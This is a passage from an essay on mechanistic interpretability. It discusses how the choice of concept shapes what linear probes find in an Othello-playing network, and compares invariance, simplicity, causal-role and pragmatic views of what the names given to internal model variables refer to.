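The choice of concept can affect what a probe finds. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear probes for black and white pieces worked poorly, while nonlinear probes worked well. Geiger and colleagues cite this as a case of nonlinear representation, but also refer readers to later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that linear probes did well when they distinguished the pieces of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("theirs").

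The two descriptions carry the same information if we also know whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let s be 1 for black and −1 for white, and let m be 1 for mine and −1 for theirs. Let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then s = pm.

If the network stores m and p as separate directions, a linear probe can find either of them but not their product, s. When the four combinations of m and p are equally common, every weighted sum of m and p is uncorrelated with s. On black's turns, p is always 1, so s equals m. A linear probe for colour trained only on those turns would work perfectly on them but give the wrong answer for every piece on white's turns.

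The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that labels discs "mine" and "theirs" can use one procedure for every move. Later layers can read these variables with a weighted sum, but a successful probe doesn't show that they do.

Changing one square wouldn't settle the question either, because on black's turn, changing a piece from mine to theirs is the same as changing it from black to white. A more informative test would change whose turn it is. If we hold "mine" and "theirs" fixed, every piece changes colour and the legal moves stay the same, whereas if we hold the colours fixed, every piece changes owner and the legal moves generally change. If a simple edit to the direction for p consistently changed every piece's colour and left the legal moves the same, that would be evidence that the network represents p separately from "mine" and "theirs".

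Linear probes show that "mine and theirs" is the simpler description of this network's activations when we measure simplicity by linear readouts. If we also allowed products of readouts, we would find both descriptions in the network.

### Three views of what names refer to

Some researchers would name only what all equivalent models share. Kori and Russo would choose the weakest notion of equivalence that still preserves the prediction, intervention or decision someone cares about. Zaghw and colleagues' result fits this view, because the stable units are whole blocks and the coordinates inside them are arbitrary.

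This view allows "velocity" and "slow tank level" as names. Its weakness is that it also allows the arbitrary mixture of slow and fast levels. Invariance can therefore rule out some names, but it gives no basis for choosing among the rest.

Simplicity alone doesn't decide between the two engineers' models, though others hold that simplicity or causal role picks out the right variables. Each model has two zero entries: the first has both in A, while the second has one in B and one in C. The companion form also has two. In the XOR experiments, preferring simpler or sparser explanations still left more than one candidate.

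When we can look inside a system, causal role gives a more substantial answer to what a name refers to. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which someone sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs match or both differ. One algorithm compares each pair and then compares the results. Another stores the result for the first pair and the final answer, but never stores the result for the second pair, although we could calculate it from the two stored values. If the second pair changes from faces to arrows, the first algorithm needs only a new way to compare arrows. If someone adapts this easily, we have a reason to attribute the separate comparisons to them, but the conclusion depends on which new cases and interventions we try.

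On a pragmatic view, a name is good if it helps someone predict or control the system, and several incompatible sets of names can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Researchers can then choose whichever explanation suits their purpose.

A label that suits one purpose can mislead when used for another. Researchers can use the plane found in Llama 3.1 8B to control the tens digit of a sum, so "carry" is a useful label for someone who wants to change the answer. But someone who took the label to mean that the model needs this plane to carry would wrongly expect addition to fail without it. This matters for monitoring, which aims to understand what a model does when nobody is intervening.
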